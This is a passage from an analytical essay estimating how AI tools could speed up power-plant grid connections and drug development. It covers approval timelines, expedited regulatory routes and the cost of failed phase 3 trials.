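Power plants would benefit in the same way. The typical time from a grid agreement to operation was 35 months in 2024, but it has been as short as 11. If it returned to 11, AI that did the engineering studies ten times as fast would cut the total from 31 months to 13, making the process 2.4 times as fast, compared with 1.5 times if the wait stayed at 35 months.

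A faster approval route doesn't guarantee a shorter total time. AJMC (2026) reports a study in which recent American drugs on expedited routes took a median of 9.35 years in total, slightly longer than the 9.22 years for drugs on the standard route. The expedited routes may still save time, because the drugs on the two routes may differ in difficulty. Teslo thinks that without deep regulatory reform, AI tools for drafting applications and matching patients to trials will help only slightly.

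Companies that overlap trials lose money when drugs fail, so a science-only AI could help indirectly by reducing failures. Sertkaya and Berger put the average cost of phase 3 at $89.3 million. Suppose a company spends a third of that before it knows the phase 2 result. At the current phase 2 success rate of 35.9%, it would waste about $53 million on failures for every drug that passes. If AI halved the number of failures per success, the waste would fall to about $27 million, and more companies might decide that the time saved was worth the money.
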